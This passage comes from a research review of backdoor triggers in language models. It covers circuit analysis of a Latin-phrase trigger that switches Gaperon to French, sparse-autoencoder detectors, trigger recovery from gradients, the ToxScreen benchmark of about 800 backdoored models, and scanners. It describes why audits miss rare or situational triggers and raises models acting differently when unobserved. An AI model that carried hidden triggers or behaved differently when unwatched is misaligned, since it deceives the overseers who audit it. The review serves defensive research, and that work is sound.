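They also found that information about the trigger comes together early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8B model, mostly with 100 prompts:

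1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last of them.
2. The last token carries the signal through the middle layers. A classifier trained to tell French from English labels this token as English for much of the way.
3. The MLP in the final layer turns the signal into higher scores for French words. Restoring this MLP's output alone recovers about 62% of the trigger's effect.

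No single head in layers 3 to 6 accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. A circuit search that discarded everything below 5% would drop all of these heads, even if every prompt contained the trigger. If only one prompt in 10,000 contained it, the strongest head's average effect across prompts would be about 0.0003% of the trigger's full effect.

Kulumba and colleagues found no stable direction for French in layers 16 to 29, so their measurements support a weaker claim than the one they make, which is that the signal in the middle layers is orthogonal to the model's representation of French. They did show that the classifier misses a signal that the output depends on. Overwriting the last token's activations at any layer removed nearly all of the language switch, although this is partly expected, since the model predicts the next word from that token.

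### Separating the trigger's signal with sparse autoencoders

In *LLM Forensics* (2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, on the 1B and 8B Gaperon models. They looked for features that are active at the end of a trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

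They also varied how much triggered text the autoencoders saw in training, so this is the closest thing to an experiment on trigger frequency. The table shows the highest F1 score of any feature they found in the 8B model.

| Triggered examples in the autoencoder's training data | French, layer 15 | German, layer 15 | French, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| About 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
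| About 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

These are the best results from many autoencoders. For the main type of autoencoder at layer 15, the median French score was 0.32 when triggered examples made up 0.02% of the data and 1.00 when they made up 1%. An analyst who trained a single autoencoder on the rarer mixture would probably have gotten a poor detector.

Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to pick out the features, even in the autoencoders trained without triggers, so their results don't show what an auditor could find without a trigger. Some of the autoencoders have 131,072 features, and such an auditor would not know which to look at.

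F1 also depends on how common the trigger is in the test data. Suppose a feature fires on every triggered input and on one ordinary input in 1,000. If half the test inputs contain the trigger, 99.9% of the feature's activations are on triggered inputs. If one input in 10,000 contains it, only about 9% are.

A feature that detects the trigger may also play no role in the model's response to it. At layer 15, some attention and MLP output features detected the trigger with a perfect F1 score, but removing them had little or no effect on the language switch. Residual stream features had more effect. In one autoencoder, removing a selected group of them cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to prompts without the trigger produced French 89% of the time.

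A feature from an autoencoder trained on data without the trigger made the model write German 93% of the time. An auditor who found this feature would know how to produce the behaviour but would be no closer to finding the Latin trigger phrase.

### Working backwards from the behaviour

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers, assuming that an auditor can guess what a model might do but not what would trigger it. They trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply to prompts about fruit, fruit together with snow sports, or astrology written in prophetic language. The models gave this reply to between 91% and 96% of 100 triggered prompts and to at most 1% of 100 others.

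Their simplest method works as follows:

1. Take a set of prompts that don't contain the trigger.
2. Use gradients to find the change in an early layer's activations that would make the fixed reply more likely.
3. See which sparse autoencoder features point in the direction of that change, and read the likely trigger off their labels.

A more elaborate version searches directly for a small combination of features that produces the reply. It recovered all three triggers. In a blind test, one researcher built the astrology model and a second knew only its reply. The search returned a short list of candidate features, including one for astrological signs and one for divine guidance. The second researcher then identified the trigger by writing prompts that combined the candidates.

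This approach doesn't depend on the trigger frequency, because no prompt has to contain the trigger by chance. Like importance sampling, it requires some hint of the trigger in the gradients before the trigger is present. With the two-part trigger, the simple method at first found features for snow but not for fruit. It found the fruit features only after the researchers switched to prompts about snow.

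The methods failed in more realistic cases. In one, Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas. They then tried to identify the trigger, a peanut allergy, from the fact that the model sometimes warns people about bananas. They found changes that made the model give the warning, but the features involved had no recognizable connection with peanuts.

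They also tried an unmodified Llama model. Starting from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", they looked for the concept of Mars, the planet these moons orbit. The simple method ranked a Mars-related feature in its top ten, alongside unrelated features, at only one of three layers. The elaborate method never ranked a Mars-related feature in its top ten.

Qin and colleagues regard their successes as weak evidence because the toy models always gave the same reply, which may make the mechanism unusually easy to trace, and because each reply was related to its trigger. The relation between reply and trigger may matter less, since they could still recover the fruit trigger from the words "I won't answer". Methods that used no knowledge of the reply failed even on the fruit model.

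### A benchmark of 800 models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested trigger recovery on a much larger scale. The auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. The benchmark contains about 800 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours include answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, and writing negatively about a particular person. Triggered examples made up 10% of the training mixture for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest. The researchers measured behaviour separately on prompts with and without the trigger.

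Gradient-based searches for a prompt that produces the behaviour never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are other strings that get a model to misbehave.

Simply trying candidate triggers one at a time did better. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. The trigger produced the behaviour more often than any other candidate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and was in the top three in 17.

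This shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it. It doesn't show that an auditor would think to try it, because the list always included the trigger and the researchers inserted each candidate where the trigger had been in training. An auditor could try every one-token trigger, but 24,000 tokens can form nearly 14 trillion three-token sequences.

Some of the first-place rankings also mean little. In one 4B model that labels requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates changed the label too. In another 4B model, trained to answer harmful requests, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

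Hughes and colleagues state that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, which seems too strong. In one 7B model trained to mislabel requests, the trigger ranked only 23rd, although the strongest backdoor for that model and task worked 100% of the time. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the abstract for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, concludes more cautiously that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

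The researchers found a way to separate triggers from many of the jailbreaks. They measured how strongly small changes to the input affect the model's dependence on the weights behind a behaviour such as refusal. Planted triggers generally reduced this effect more than jailbreaks did. A companion post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, reports that a scan based on this idea recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two gradient-based prompt searches.

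Flagging a model as backdoored is easier than finding its trigger. Many of the backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak, and some of their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, moved by up to 10 percentage points. However, the researchers measured these changes against matching models trained without the backdoor, which their auditor wouldn't have. The changes are also side effects of the training, so a rare branch without side effects wouldn't produce them.

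### Searching without knowing the behaviour

In the companion post, Hughes and colleagues argue that an auditor who doesn't know the intended behaviour can't defend against a good backdoor. The main counterexample is a scanner from Microsoft, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, and they report that it recovered working triggers for several kinds of backdoor in a broad range of models.

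The scanner relies on models memorizing some of their training examples. It collects 510 outputs that may contain memorized text, picks out the phrases that recur, and tests each one for signs that it is a trigger. For example, a trigger tends to make the model's output less varied, and the other tokens in the prompt tend to attend to it only weakly. The scanner doesn't need a triggered prompt, so it doesn't matter how rarely the trigger occurs in ordinary use. But the model must have memorized examples that contain the trigger, and a model that learned a condition gradually from varied text may have no such examples to reproduce.

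TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, compared detection methods on many kinds of AI model. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches to examining a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies without running the model, so it doesn't depend on a trigger appearing. It worked best on smaller models when the analysts had reference models, and much less well on large models, where the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from the model to the trigger, was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but it needs far more computation.

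Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models because there are too many possible text inputs to search. Bullwinkel's scanner avoids this problem by searching only phrases that the model produces.

Detection rates also depend on how the researchers made the test models. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, by Yan, Mo and colleagues, varied how backdoors were planted and found that the success of existing detectors depends heavily on how intensively the model was trained. A high detection rate on one collection of models may therefore not carry over to another. ToxScreen includes several training rates but reports its look-up results by model and type of backdoor, not by training rate.

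### Triggers that are broader than intended

Language models have learned looser trigger conditions than their builders intended, as the digit-sum network might if it ignored the last digit of its trigger. The three Latin words switch Gaperon-8B to French 98.9% of the time in the right order, but they also work about 96% of the time in four of the five other orders and 70% of the time in reverse order. Hughes and colleagues planted a trigger made of phrases for Joe Biden and found that phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, up to 97% of the time. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random fragments of a five-token trigger on a very small model, a single token was enough about half the time.

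A looser condition helps auditors, because an approximate trigger may expose the behaviour. But it also makes planted models harder to use as tests, because a candidate counted as a false positive may have set off the planted branch. The 4B model that changed its label for 97% of random candidates may have learned to respond to almost any stray token in that position. An experimenter who needs the trigger frequency should measure it on the trained model instead of relying on the design.

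### Whether planted triggers resemble conditions that training produces

Researchers study planted triggers partly because they worry about triggers that nobody planted, such as a model behaving differently when it infers that nobody is watching. Kulumba and colleagues argue that any triggered behaviour requires a model to detect the trigger, carry a signal through the middle layers and redirect the output. Lasnier and colleagues' finding that planted triggers used heads that already handled language supports comparing the two kinds of trigger.

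Ordinary training also produces branches that resemble backdoors. Hughes and colleagues give the example of starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:", which switches a model's language much as the Latin phrases do. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural Trojans" by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker may be able to exploit these shortcuts like planted triggers. Some of the programme's methods could also help find these flaws.

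However, models can solve the same problem in different ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their models process triggers somewhat separately from the rest of the prompt. This separation was strongest in models trained to produce one fixed sentence and weaker in models trained to write insecure code, so it may depend on the trained behaviour. Kulumba and colleagues warn against assuming that their circuit is typical of other backdoors.

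The way researchers train these models may also be unrepresentative. Hughes and colleagues object that most experiments use low-compute fine-tuning to make a specific phrase trigger a specific behaviour. A capable model might instead respond to its overall situation, in which case there would be no trigger phrase to find.

Models also tend to see many examples of a planted trigger during training. Antoun and colleagues briefly tried another model family, Apertus, whose pretraining data included a trigger in 50 conversations, each repeated twice. The trigger did not work reliably in their early tests, possibly because it had so few examples. Researchers prefer to study triggers that work, so the published results may mostly concern branches that the model learned unusually well.

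In the most direct comparison, Qin and colleagues recovered three planted triggers but not the conditions behind ordinary factual answers. The comparison is imperfect because the planted models had fixed replies and the researchers didn't check whether adding a Mars feature could produce the names of Mars's moons. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a method that finds planted triggers will find natural ones.

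Failures on simple backdoors may generalise to sophisticated ones better than successes do. Hughes and colleagues argue that a defence that fails on simple backdoors will probably fail on more sophisticated ones. This is reasonable for methods that search for a string of tokens, but perhaps not for methods that search for concepts. An arbitrary string like "abc123" has no meaning for these methods to find, whereas a model that responds to being deployed probably has to represent deployment somewhere. Qin and colleagues chose meaningful triggers partly for this reason. A method that fails on a meaningless password could still find the kind of condition that worries safety researchers more.
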